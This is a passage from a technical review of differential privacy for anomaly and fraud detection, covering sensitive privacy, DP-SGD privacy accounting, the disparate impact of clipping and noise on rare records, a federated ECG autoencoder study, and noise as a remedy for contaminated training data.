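A fraud team can therefore still check a payment it already has, but the limit stops anyone from learning through the answer that an unusual record exists. An investigator who asks whether a hospital holds an abnormal patient record matching a certain description wants the very fact that DP hides, and so does a researcher who wants a list of the outliers in a dataset. Rephrasing the question can't help them, so their only choices are a large ε or a weaker guarantee.

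### Sensitive privacy

Asif and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee, sensitive privacy, which fully protects records that are normal or nearly so and gives less protection to clear anomalies. A curator can't just list the normal records and protect only those, because the list would leak information about other records.

Their solution defines protection for every possible record, whether or not it is in the data. A record is k-sensitive with respect to a dataset if adding or removing at most k records could make it normal. Under the (β, r) rule, this is true exactly when at least β + 1 − k records lie within r of it. With β = 100 and k = 10, any possible record with 91 or more records within r of it is sensitive.

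Next they redefine neighbours as two datasets that differ in one record, where that record is k-sensitive with respect to at least one of the datasets. A program is (ε, k)-sensitively private if it satisfies the usual ε inequality for all of these neighbours. Every normal record and every k-sensitive anomaly therefore has the same guarantee as under ε-DP.

For any other anomaly, the datasets with and without it are not neighbours, but a chain of neighbours can still connect them. One such chain adds ordinary records around the anomaly until the area is crowded, removes the anomaly, and then removes the added records. Each step can shift the odds by up to a factor of e^ε. For a lone record with β = 100 and k = 10, the chain has at least 181 steps, so at ε = 0.1 the anomaly's guarantee is no better than ε = 18.

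The program itself hardly changes. For sensitive records it uses the same d as the DP version. For the rest it uses d = β + 1 − B, reduced by k − c if there are fewer than k copies of the record. The chance of a wrong answer for a record that is not k-sensitive is then at most

e^(−ε(β + 1 − k − B)).

The error shrinks exponentially as the area around the record gets emptier, a desirable property in an anomaly detector. The error rates below come from the formulas with β = 100, k = 10 and ε = 0.1.

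| Records within r of the point | DP: is this record here and anomalous? | Sensitive privacy, same question | DP: is this region sparse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record alone | 47.5% | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| None at all | 47.5% | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| The record and 59 others | 47.5% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| The record and 94 others | 47.5% | 47.5% | 29% |
| The record and 149 others | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

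The last two columns have similar values, and if k = 1 they are identical for every record in the data. So for an auditor who already holds the record, sensitive privacy is no more accurate than plain DP with the region question. It can also distinguish a lone payment from an empty spot, but only by giving up the lone payment's privacy.

Raising k protects more records but makes the answers less accurate. Once k exceeds β, every possible record is sensitive and the definition becomes ordinary DP. Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou (2021) pointed out in *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy* that anomalies can lose all protection when r = 0, which means only exact matches count as similar. Suppose a bank with a single lighthouse keeper among its customers flags any occupation that at most 100 customers share, with k = 10. No chain of neighbours connects the data that includes the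 lighthouse keeper to the data that doesn't, so a sensitively private program may reveal that customer outright. When r is large enough for overlapping neighbourhoods to link all possible records, a chain always exists between datasets that contain at least one sensitive record, though it may be very long.

When an auditor asks several questions about the same data, the privacy loss adds up only where the questions overlap. Two questions about points more than 2r apart depend on different records, so their εs don't add up. If an auditor asks about 1,000 payments and no more than 20 of them lie within r of any one point, the total is 20ε, or 2 at ε = 0.1. The same reasoning applies to the region question under DP. The auditor has to choose the payments without looking at the bank's data, because a list drawn from the data already reveals who is in it. Asking about every payment in a dense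 cluster would use up any reasonable privacy budget.

### What the experiments found

Asif and colleagues tested both programs on five datasets, asking about each record 10,000 times. The table gives their results at ε = 0.1, where SP stands for sensitive privacy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low.

| Dataset | Records | β | F1 under DP | F1 under SP | Precision under SP | Recall under SP |
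|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Fraud | 284,807 | 1,022 | 0.687 | 0.997 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| APS Trucks | 60,000 | 282 | 0.687 | 0.994 | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Synthetic | 20,000 | 97 | 0.687 | 0.997 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 55 | 0.044 | 0.334 | 20.0% | 99.8% |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 18 | 0.224 | 0.461 | 31.0% | 89.9% |

Under DP, recall was about 52.5% on every dataset, which matches the limit for anomalies without duplicates. Sensitive privacy raised it to nearly 100% on four datasets and to 90% on Thyroid. Recall was lower on Thyroid because of its β of 18. Even a completely isolated record there is only 18 changes away from being normal, which leaves an error of 8.7% at ε = 0.1.

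The weak results on Mammography and Thyroid come mostly from false alarms. Sensitive privacy treats normal records exactly as DP does, and many normal records in a small dataset are just above the threshold. On Thyroid, a record with 25 records in range, itself included, is normal, but the program flags it 26% of the time. A precision of 20% on Mammography means four false alarms for every correct one. A larger ε or more data would help, but changing k would not, because k only affects records on the sparse side of the threshold.

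The Credit Fraud row was probably copied by mistake from the Synthetic row. The two rows agree to four decimal places in the DP and SP columns, although Credit Fraud has 14 times as many records. Both rows also give a precision of 1.01% for a baseline that flags everything. That matches the synthetic data, where 201 of 20,000 records are anomalies, but not Credit Fraud, where only 103 of 284,807 are (0.04%). Near-perfect recall on Credit Fraud is still believable, given the error formula and the similar result on APS Trucks, a set of records of truck failures, but the precision on Credit Fraud is uncertain.

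The comparison on Mammography also looks too favourable to sensitive privacy. Both programs should raise the same number of false alarms on normal records, and Asif and colleagues found that they performed equally on those records. But the published precisions imply about six times as many false alarms under DP as under sensitive privacy. If the two programs raised the same number, precision under DP would be around 12% instead of the reported 2%.

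The scores also measure agreement with the exact (β, r) rule, so a recall of 99.7% doesn't mean catching 99.7% of frauds. The stated ε doesn't cover two preparation steps that used the raw data. Asif and colleagues compressed the three datasets with the most features to between 6 and 12 features, and they searched for the r with the best F1. They suggest that an expert could set β and r, or that a private search could find them using part of the privacy budget.

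Their results held up fairly well when they raised k to 10%, 20% and 30% of β, especially on the large datasets. But in the two datasets with the most features, some anomalies had errors close to those under DP. Asif and colleagues suspect that distance measures similarity poorly in many dimensions, so that even real anomalies had nearly β records in range.

### Other ways to weaken the guarantee

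If the builder can name the unprotected people in advance, a simpler definition is enough. Michael Kearns and three colleagues proposed one in 2016 for searching social networks for targets such as terrorists. It divides the population into a protected group, which gets the full DP guarantee, and an unprotected group, which gets none. A bank could use it to share data about its own test accounts while protecting its customers. Asif and colleagues explain that the definition doesn't work for a neighbour rule, because nobody knows which records are anomalous before seeing the data, and adding a few records can change which ones are.

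One-sided DP also fixes the protected records in advance. It limits the odds in only one direction, so some outputs can prove that a protected record is absent. Sensitive privacy avoids this because its inequality holds in both directions.

In *Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection*, by Bittner, Sarwate and Wright (2018), who is unprotected depends on the data. The paper makes the strong assumption that exactly one of n + 1 people is anomalous, with an anomaly score of at least t_h, while everyone else scores at most a lower value t_ℓ. Two datasets are neighbours if both contain the anomaly and they differ in one other person. This definition, called anomaly-restricted DP, gives the anomaly no protection.

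Their search uses group testing, an idea from the Second World War for screening US draftees for syphilis by mixing blood samples. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with the belief that each person is equally likely to be the anomaly.
2. It splits the people at random into two groups that each hold about half of the probability.
3. A sensor reports the highest score in each group, with Laplace noise of scale t_ℓ/ε added.
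4. The program raises the probability of everyone in the group that appears to contain the anomaly, lowers the rest, and repeats.

The noise can be this small because the anomaly is always there. It sets the maximum in its own group whoever else is in it, and in the other group one person can change the maximum by at most t_ℓ. If the program simply picks the group with the higher noisy maximum, the chance of picking the wrong one is at most

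p = (1/2 + εg/4) · e^(−εg), where g = (t_h − t_ℓ)/t_ℓ.

At ε = 1, p is 2.7% if the anomaly's score is five times the next highest (g = 4) and 28% if it is twice the next highest (g = 1).

The main problem is the number of rounds, since each one adds ε to the total privacy loss. Halving a million people down to one takes 20 rounds even without noise, so at ε = 1 per round the total is at least 20. The ordinary people the definition is meant to protect then have practically no formal guarantee. The search makes more sense for small groups, or if it stops early and returns a shortlist.

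Bittner and colleagues tested their method on a public collection of labelled anomaly data from Yahoo, keeping only the largest anomaly in each dataset. They counted a run as a success if the anomaly was among the four most likely candidates. The error depended strongly on g. In two datasets they examined closely, g was only 0.65 and 0.70, so by the formula a single comparison at ε = 1 could be wrong about a third of the time. They set t_h and t_ℓ from the true scores, which a real user would not know. They also acknowledge that most applications would have several anomalies, and that the method needs a sensor that measures whole groups without first recording individuals.

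Sometimes the data owner can't find the anomalies alone. A small home device, for example, may have to send its data to an outside security company for analysis. Neither side can then apply a privacy definition that depends on which records are normal, because the owner doesn't know which they are and the company isn't allowed to see the raw data. *DPOAD* proposes that the two sides identify the normal records together over several rounds.

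The owner counts events in fixed categories and time windows. In the learning phase, it sends the company these counts with heavy noise added, and the company uses them to estimate the distribution of the data. In the prediction phase, the owner samples likely records from the estimated distribution and adds only enough noise to hide records like those. Clear anomalies change the counts by more than the noise, so they remain visible.

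The scheme satisfies random DP, which allows the ε bound to fail for a small share γ of the dataset pairs that the distribution would produce. Because anomalies are rare in the distribution, the bound can fail for exactly the pairs that differ in an anomaly. The scheme also depends on the company following the protocol honestly, since a company that lied about the distribution could persuade the owner to add too little noise.

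In *DPOAD*'s experiments, accuracy rose by up to 100% on parking data, by 100–500% on credit card data, and by 300–600% on network and building data, compared with ordinary Laplace noise and an earlier method that also samples sensitivities. These gains are relative to weak baselines, so the resulting accuracy can still be low.

Another option is to keep the guarantee unchanged and release something other than whether the record is anomalous. Okada and colleagues publish how many outliers a part of the data contains, without naming any. Even that count needs a lot of noise under a neighbour rule, because removing one record can change it greatly. With β = 100, for example, removing one of 101 identical records turns the other 100 into anomalies. *PCOR* (2021) takes the outlier as known and uses a differentially private search to release the context in which it stands out. For example, a salary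 that is ordinary across a company may be very unusual among its trainees.

### The unusual but innocent

All the weaker guarantees that expose anomalies have the same ethical problem. People who have done nothing wrong, such as a patient with a rare disease or a customer with odd but legal habits, would lose protection along with the fraudsters. Outlier privacy, which Edward Lui and Rafael Pass proposed in 2015, does the opposite and gives outliers more protection than everyone else. This suits data in which unusual people are the easiest to identify, but it makes anomalies harder to find than under plain DP.

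Asif and colleagues reply that privacy law already allows exceptions, citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as permitting the loss of privacy for illegal activity. They also stress that protection declines gradually, so a slightly unusual person loses little privacy and typically only extreme anomalies lose a lot. Bittner and colleagues similarly argue that anomalies may deserve scrutiny even if it invades their privacy, with suitable policies governing what happens next.

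The legal reply covers fraud but not illness or eccentricity. It also assumes that the rule correctly identifies fraudsters, but a distance rule uses no legal criteria. A normal record that is flagged by mistake because of the noise stays fully protected, because protection depends on the true data and not on the program's answer. The people who lose protection are those whom the rule itself classifies as clearly anomalous.

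The gradual decline helps people near the threshold, but it can't help a clear anomaly much. The limit given at the start also implies a minimum ε for any given accuracy. If a program has an error rate of at most t both when a record is present and when it is absent, the effective ε for that record is at least ln((1 − t)/t). That is 2.2 for an error rate of 10%, 4.6 for 1% and 6.9 for 0.1%. In the example with β = 100 and k = 10, the effective ε of the yes-or-no answer is about 9.7 for a lone record, compared with 0.1 for a normal one. No better definition can avoid this, because accurately answering whether the record is present discloses that information.

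A builder should therefore use the region question under plain DP whenever the person asking already has the record. This protects innocent outliers at the same ε as everyone else and loses no accuracy. Sensitive privacy fits the narrower case where investigators have a legal right to learn that an unusual record exists. The builder should then set k as high as the required accuracy allows. In medical data, the anomalies are often the most vulnerable patients, and it is hard to see who would have that right.

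## Training a detector with noisy gradients

A detector that only scores new payments avoids the limit on asking about single records, but it must first learn from old payments without revealing them. For neural networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues set out in its standard form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

Each step of ordinary training uses a batch of records to compute a gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on those records. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A record that the model handles badly usually has a large gradient, so it strongly influences the parameters. DP-SGD limits the influence of any one record and adds noise to hide what remains.

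### One training step

Suppose there are N records, and the builder has chosen an average batch size L, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ. One step works as follows:

1. The program picks each record independently with probability q = L/N.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
3. It shortens every gradient that is longer than C to length C, which gives ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
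4. It adds the clipped gradients together.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. It divides the noisy sum by L to get an average.
7. It moves the parameters θ against that average, by a step size η.
8. It updates a running account of the privacy spent.

In one line, the update is

θ ← θ − (η/L) · (Σ ḡᵢ + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²I).

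Adding or removing one record changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, so step 5 is the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. If L is a fixed number, dividing by it is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. However, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that real code often divides by a number that depends on the data, which can weaken the guarantee.

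Suppose a bank trains on 60,000 payments with batch size L = 600, noise multiplier σ = 4 and clipping norm C = 1. If all 600 clipped gradients in a batch had length 1 and pointed the same way, their sum would have length 600, and the noise in that direction would have a standard deviation of 4. But noise is added in every direction, so in a network with 70,000 parameters its total length is about 4 × √70,000 ≈ 1,060, more than the sum's maximum of 600. Training still works because the noise points a different way at each step and mostly cancels, while the gradients from a pattern that many payments share keep pointing the same way.

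### Adding up thousands of steps

Every step uses some of the privacy budget. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 steps, which is 100 passes over the data, and sets δ = 10⁻⁵. Each payment is in only 1% of the batches, so a single step uses little of the budget, about ε = 0.02. But simply adding up all 10,000 steps gives a total ε above 220, which is effectively no protection.

Plain addition is so pessimistic because it counts the largest possible privacy loss at every step. The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of how many times more likely its result is with the payment in the data than without it. At most steps this is close to zero, and it is often negative, which means the result is slightly more likely without the payment. Over thousands of steps these small amounts partly cancel, and the likely total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A privacy accountant is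 a program that tracks this total more precisely than the general composition rules can.

The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues computes, for each step, a quantity based on the privacy loss c and a positive number λ:

α(λ) = ln E[e^(λc)].

These quantities add up across steps. For any ε, the total δ is then at most e^(α(λ) − λε), where α(λ) is now the sum over all steps, and the accountant picks the λ that makes this smallest. When q is small, one step contributes approximately

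α(λ) ≈ q² · λ(λ + 1) · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) / 2.

For the bank, 10,000 steps add up to 0.0322·λ(λ + 1). Solving for ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives

ε ≈ 0.0322·(λ + 1) + 11.5/λ.

ε is lowest at about λ = 19, where it is 0.64 + 0.61 = 1.25. Abadi and colleagues computed α(λ) exactly for these settings and got 1.26.

| Way of adding up the same 10,000 steps | Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | about 220 |
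| Strong composition, a sharper general rule | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| Normal approximation | about 0.94 |

The last row relies on the fact that a sum of many small random amounts is close to normally distributed. The whole run then reveals about as much as one Gaussian release from the full dataset, with a ratio of sensitivity to noise of

μ = q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where T is the number of steps. For the bank μ is 0.254, and the exact condition of Balle and Wang turns this into ε ≈ 0.94. The formula is handy for planning, but it can understate ε slightly, so a bank shouldn't publish the result as its guarantee. It also shows what drives the cost. If σ is large, μ is close to q√T/σ, so four times as many steps roughly double ε. Abadi and colleagues found the same with their accountant, which gave 2.55 for 40,000 steps.

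The noise is identical in all four rows, so a lower ε comes only from tighter privacy accounting. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) analyses a single DP-SGD step with a measure closely related to α(λ), and many accountants build on that analysis. Others compute the distribution of the privacy loss numerically, which *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) describes as accurate to within a small error. Builders don't need to write their own accountant. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) names Opacus and dp-accounting as widely used libraries with modern accountants.

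Privacy accounting is still improving. Some numerical accountants are called lossless because they lose nothing when combining steps, but they assume a worst case for each step that can be too pessimistic over a long run. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) gives a new Rényi accountant that yields a lower ε than lossless ones when there are many steps, though not always when there are few. It therefore helps to check that two detectors used the same accountant before comparing their stated ε.

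The stated ε may also be too high for a bank that releases only the finished model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) points out that standard accounting holds even against an attacker who sees the model after every training step. An attacker who sees only the finished model may learn less, but this has been proved only in certain cases.

### Clipping turns the update away from rare records

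Clipping and noise harm a detector in different ways, and both hurt it most on rare records. Suppose that in a batch of 600 payments, 597 are ordinary and have gradients of length 0.2, because the model already handles them well. The other three are frauds with gradients of length 20. If the gradients within each group point in the same direction, the ordinary gradients add up to a length of about 119 and the fraud gradients to 60. Clipping at C = 1 leaves the ordinary total unchanged but cuts the fraud total to 3, so it falls from about half the ordinary total to about a fortieth.

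Clipping shortens the update and also changes its direction. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tested the two effects separately on images of handwritten digits, after removing most of the 8s from the training data. They trained two models without noise, one on updates with the original direction and the clipped length, and the other on updates with the clipped direction and the original length. The first model recognised 93.5% of the 8s and 99.0% of the 2s, a common digit. The second recognised 84.1% of the 8s and 96.8% of the 2s. A larger step size can make up for the shorter updates but not for the change in direction.

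Clipping depends only on the length of a record's gradient, so rarity affects it only indirectly. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier cases where an overrepresented group lost more accuracy because its records were complex and had larger gradients. In anomaly detection, rare records usually have large gradients, because the model gets few chances to learn them and so continues to fit them poorly.

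### Noise drowns what clipping leaves

In the same batch, the noise in the direction of the frauds has a standard deviation of 4, more than the 3 that the frauds contribute after clipping. The ordinary payments contribute 30 times the noise in their direction. Without clipping, the frauds' contribution of 60 would also have been easy to distinguish from the noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found the same interaction between clipping and noise in another experiment with digits. They cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, so a batch of 256 images held only two or three. A model trained without clipping or noise recognised 97% of the 8s. With either one alone it recognised 93%, but with both it recognised only 77%, while accuracy on the 2s was still 98%. Training with both gave ε = 6.23 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which is a weak guarantee.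 A builder can't drop either step and keep the guarantee, because clipping alone gives no differential privacy, and without clipping a single example could change the gradient by more than any fixed amount of noise can hide.

Esipova and colleagues argue that clipping matters more because noise has an average of zero, so its errors tend to cancel over training. This is right for patterns with enough records. Suppose m records share a pattern and all pull in one direction at full strength C. Over T steps their total pull is about m·q·T·C, while the noise in that direction grows only to σC√T. The ratio of the two is

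m · q√T / σ.

For the bank, this ratio is m/4. By the end of training, the signal from 300 frauds with a shared pattern could reach 75 times the noise, but the signal from three would reach only 0.75 times. Real records do worse because their gradients differ from each other and change as the model learns. Longer training doesn't help a rare pattern, because at a fixed ε more steps require more noise, and q√T/σ stays about the same. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise found that extra passes over the data used up privacy budget without closing the gap.

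Two recent theoretical papers reach similar conclusions for small two-layer networks. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) gives an error bound in which the part due to noise is inversely proportional to the product of a group's share of the data, how much of its gradient is left after clipping, and the strength of its features relative to the noise. Halving a group's share therefore doubles that part of the bound. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates the features a class shares from the unusual details a model has to memorise to recognise atypical members. In its simulations at ε = 8, private training almost stopped the memorising, while the model still learned the shared features. On real images, non-private models were about equally accurate on typical and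 atypical examples, but private models did clearly worse on the atypical ones.

Memorised details are also what membership inference exploits, so some of this loss is the protection working as intended.

The size of the extra loss varies a lot between datasets. Demelius and colleagues found that DP widened the gap between groups on some datasets but not on others, and that a wider gap in accuracy did not always come with a wider gap in AUROC or AUPRC. The gap can also narrow because the model gets worse for everyone. In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise smiles in 30,000 photographs, mostly of women. At ε = 1.15 the gap between women and men was often smaller than at weaker privacy levels, but when men made up 10% of the photographs, overall accuracy had dropped from 92% to 71%. A builder should therefore check accuracy on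 rare records as well as the gap.

### How many examples a rare pattern needs

Group privacy gives a minimum that no private training method can beat. Suppose m training records show a certain kind of fraud, and the bank wants the finished model to react to that fraud. It should react with probability 0.9 if the m records are in the data, and with probability 0.05 if they are not. The model's reaction is an output of private training, so the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^(mε), apart from a tiny term for δ:

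0.9 ≤ e^(mε) · 0.05.

Therefore e^(mε) must be at least 18, so mε must be at least ln 18 ≈ 2.9. This requires at least 3 examples at ε = 1 and 29 at ε = 0.1.

The minimum for DP-SGD is higher because its noise is Gaussian. Under the normal approximation, m records together shift the result by at most mμ standard deviations. To react 90% of the time in one case and 5% in the other requires a shift of 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.93 standard deviations, so m must be at least 2.93/μ.

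| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest examples, any private method | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Fewest examples, DP-SGD with δ = 10⁻⁵ | about 90 | 11 | 5 |

The bank in the example, with μ = 0.254, would need at least 12 examples. If the guarantee protects customers rather than single payments, m counts customers, so a thief who makes 50 payments from one account provides only one example. The minimum holds for every training method with that ε, so giving the rare records extra weight doesn't lower it.

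These numbers are necessary but far from sufficient, because they only concern whether the model can react to one fixed input, and a useful classifier has to recognise frauds that differ from the ones it has seen. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the 8s to 50 examples, their private model failed to learn the digit at any ε below 10. Fifty is many times the minimum in the table, but handwritten 8s vary, and each variation had only a few examples.

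For a bank with 300 confirmed frauds, the total matters less than the number of frauds of each kind. If 250 of them use the same card-testing trick, a private classifier could plausibly learn that trick at ε = 1, but it cannot reliably learn a new trick that appears only twice.

### Learning only the ordinary pattern

An autoencoder trained on ordinary payments doesn't have to learn fraud, so the minimum above applies only to the ordinary pattern, which has thousands of examples. Models trained with DP-SGD usually learn patterns with that many examples well. Abadi and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 handwritten digits, roughly 6,000 of each, and its accuracy was 98.3% without DP, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5.

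In principle, private training should reduce detection performance less for an autoencoder than for a classifier that has to learn what fraud looks like, and the noise may even help if the training data accidentally includes a few frauds.

But the ordinary data contain rare patterns too. If only eight customers run mobile libraries, a model trained at ε = 1 can't reliably learn what their payments look like, so it will reconstruct them badly. The builder avoids missing rare frauds but gets more false alarms on rare legitimate customers. An autoencoder also has to reconstruct ordinary records noticeably better than abnormal ones. If the noise blurs all its reconstructions, the scores of the two groups move closer together.

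### An autoencoder for heartbeats

Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, using PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second heart recordings from 18,885 patients. They trained autoencoders only on normal recordings, 6,294 of them, and checked whether abnormal recordings had a higher reconstruction error.

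The training recordings were split among ten simulated hospitals, which held between 27 and 2,045 each. In each of 50 rounds, every hospital trained the shared model for five passes over its own recordings, and a server averaged the results. Each hospital ran DP-SGD locally with C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so the server never received an update without noise. The reported ε is the guarantee for a single recording over all 50 rounds.

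The table lists results for a convolutional autoencoder, which picks out local shapes in the signal, and a variational autoencoder, which also adds randomness to its compressed layer.

| | No DP | ε = 24 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, variational | 0.741 | 0.640 | 0.633 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| AUROC, convolutional | 0.731 | 0.629 | 0.616 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Seconds per round, variational | 8.5 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
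| Seconds per round, convolutional | 10.9 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 12.9 |

DP added 2 to 6 seconds to each round, or less than five minutes over the whole run. It hurt detection much more than speed, and most of that loss had already appeared at ε = 24, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. At the study's alert threshold, the variational model without DP flagged 8.6% of abnormal recordings and 0.8% of normal ones. At ε = 1, it flagged 7.3% and 2.4%. An abnormal recording was therefore about 11 times as likely as a normal one to raise an alert without DP, but only about 3 times as likely at ε = 1.

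The two models have the same AUROC to three decimal places at both ε = 4 and ε = 1, which suggests that neither learned anything useful. Akyol and colleagues think that the noise overwhelmed the gradients and that the models reconstructed every recording as roughly the average one. If so, the anomaly score is just the distance between a recording and the average, which can be computed without a neural network. An AUROC of 0.61 is then probably close to what one would get without training.

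Akyol and colleagues recommend ε = 4 for clinical use, but in their main comparison ε = 1 gave the same AUROC with much stronger privacy. In a separate set of runs with the variational model, ε = 4 did slightly better, at 0.619 against 0.610. Neither result would justify using the model in a clinic.

A rough calculation shows why the model did not learn the ordinary pattern, despite thousands of examples. The largest hospital used batches of 64, so 50 rounds of five passes come to about 8,000 steps. Under the normal approximation, ε = 1 requires a noise multiplier of about 10 for that many steps. The convolutional model has roughly 1.4 million parameters, so the noise added at each step is about 12,000 clipping norms long, while the sum of 64 clipped gradients is at most 64 clipping norms long. The noise is therefore nearly 200 times as long as the largest possible signal, compared with less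 than twice as long for the bank's network. A much smaller model or far more recordings might have given a very different result.

The results for individual diagnoses don't show how DP affects each one, so they can't show which patients lose most. Akyol and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.49, with and without DP, for heart attacks, other changes in the wave after each beat, enlarged heart muscle and conduction problems. They conclude that DP did not badly harm detection of any diagnosis. But these values are slightly worse than random guessing even without DP, so there was no detection ability for DP to reduce. The values are also inconsistent with the overall AUROC of 0.74. The test compared each diagnosis with the same normal recordings, so the overall figure should be close to the average of the four. One of the two calculations must be wrong.

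The stated ε also does not cover two uses of the raw data. The researchers rescaled the signals with statistics from the training set, and they set the alert threshold from the errors on normal validation recordings.

Akyol and colleagues believe that noise hurts reconstruction-based detectors more abruptly than classifiers. They point to a classifier that other researchers trained on heart recordings with DP-SGD, which reached an AUROC of about 0.81. That classifier learned from 1.56 million recordings, about 250 times as many as the autoencoders had, which alone could explain the difference. Settling the question would require training both kinds of detector on the same recordings at the same ε.

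## When noise improves detection

Akyol and colleagues trained heartbeat autoencoders only on recordings already labelled as normal, and noise made the autoencoders worse. Most developers don't have such clean data. A bank's past payments include frauds that nobody noticed, and if there are enough of them, an autoencoder trained on those payments learns to reconstruct frauds well and stops flagging them.

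This contamination can greatly impair detection. In a test reported in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), random anomalies equal to 1% of the training data cut the F1 of a sequence autoencoder from 0.88 to 0.44 and that of the local outlier factor from 0.88 to 0.40. Other detectors, including the isolation forest, lost much less.

In 2019, Du and colleagues proposed differential privacy as a remedy for frauds hidden in the training data, because a noisy model should fit them badly and keep giving them high anomaly scores. They supported this with a theorem and three sets of experiments.

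### The theorem

The theorem concerns a model's loss on a record, scaled between 0 and 1. For an autoencoder, the loss is the reconstruction error. Du and colleagues compare the trained model with the ideal model, which has the lowest possible average loss on ordinary records. They call a record an outlier if its loss under the ideal model is at least T above that average. They also assume that private training on n clean records gives a model whose expected loss on any record is within ξ of the ideal model's. ξ increases with more noise and decreases with more data.

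Now add c outliers to the n ordinary training records. With probability at least 1 − γ, the expected loss on an outlier exceeds the expected loss on an ordinary record by at least

T − 2 · [ξ + (e^ε − 1 + δ) · √(n/2 · ln(2/γ)) + e^(cε) − 1 + c·e^(cε)·δ].

A larger gap makes the outlier easier to detect. Lowering ε shrinks every term in the brackets except ξ, which grows because the model learns less. A middle value of ε should therefore be best, and that value should be lower when there are more outliers, because c always appears together with ε.

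The formula gives the right intuition but almost never a useful number. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so T is at most 1, and the bound is positive only if the brackets add to less than 0.5. With n = 60,000 and γ = 0.05, the square root is about 333. Even with a perfect learner (ξ = 0) and no outliers, ε must be below 0.0015 for the bound to be positive. With 6,000 outliers and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit falls to about 0.00006. The square root also grows with n, so the bound weakens as the bank collects more data, though this weakening is probably an artefact of the proof.

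A simpler bound works better for small numbers of outliers. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) studies attackers who add bad records to training data, and proves a limit on how far c such records can lower any cost that is never negative. An anomaly score can play the part of the cost. If a fraud would get an expected score of J from a model trained on clean data, then after c bad records its expected score is still at least

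e^(−cε) · J,

apart from a tiny term for δ. Ten hidden frauds at ε = 0.1 can cut the score to 37% of its clean value at worst. Fifty could cut it to 0.7%, so by then the guarantee is practically worthless. DP itself protects a detector from contamination only while cε is around 1 or less.

### Letters among the digits

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues built training sets of 60,000 images, mostly handwritten digits, with 0.1% to 10% replaced by printed letters. They trained autoencoders for 60 passes with C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then measured how well the reconstruction error identified the letters. The table gives the AUPRC for outliers, meaning the letters in the training data. This report adds the ε column, calculated with the normal approximation for their batches of 200, except at a noise multiplier of 0.1, where that approximation fails and the value is a rough estimate.

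| Noise multiplier | ε per image | 0.1% letters | 0.5% letters | 5% letters | 10% letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no guarantee | 0.999 | 0.921 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| 0 (clipping only) | no guarantee | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.839 | 0.778 |
| 0.1 | thousands | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.922 | 0.856 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.949 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.968 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.902 | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
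| 50 | 0.02 | 0.659 | 0.703 | 0.866 | 0.885 |

When letters made up 10% of the training data, a noise multiplier of 10 raised the AUPRC from 0.722 to 0.971. When they made up 0.1%, the same noise lowered it from 0.999 to 0.902. Without noise, the model had learned almost nothing from those 60 letters, so adding noise only made it learn the digits less accurately. Results for novelties, tested with 1,000 new letters mixed with 10,000 new digits, followed the same pattern. With 10% letters in training, the AUPRC for novelties rose from 0.681 to 0.975.

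How much of this gain comes from privacy depends on the contamination rate. At 0.5%, clipping without noise achieved 97% of the largest improvement in the table. At 10%, clipping alone achieved 23%, and about half came with noise so weak that ε is in the thousands or higher. The rest needed a noise multiplier of 5 or 10, so the best detection came at settings that also give strong privacy for each image. Still more noise made detection worse.

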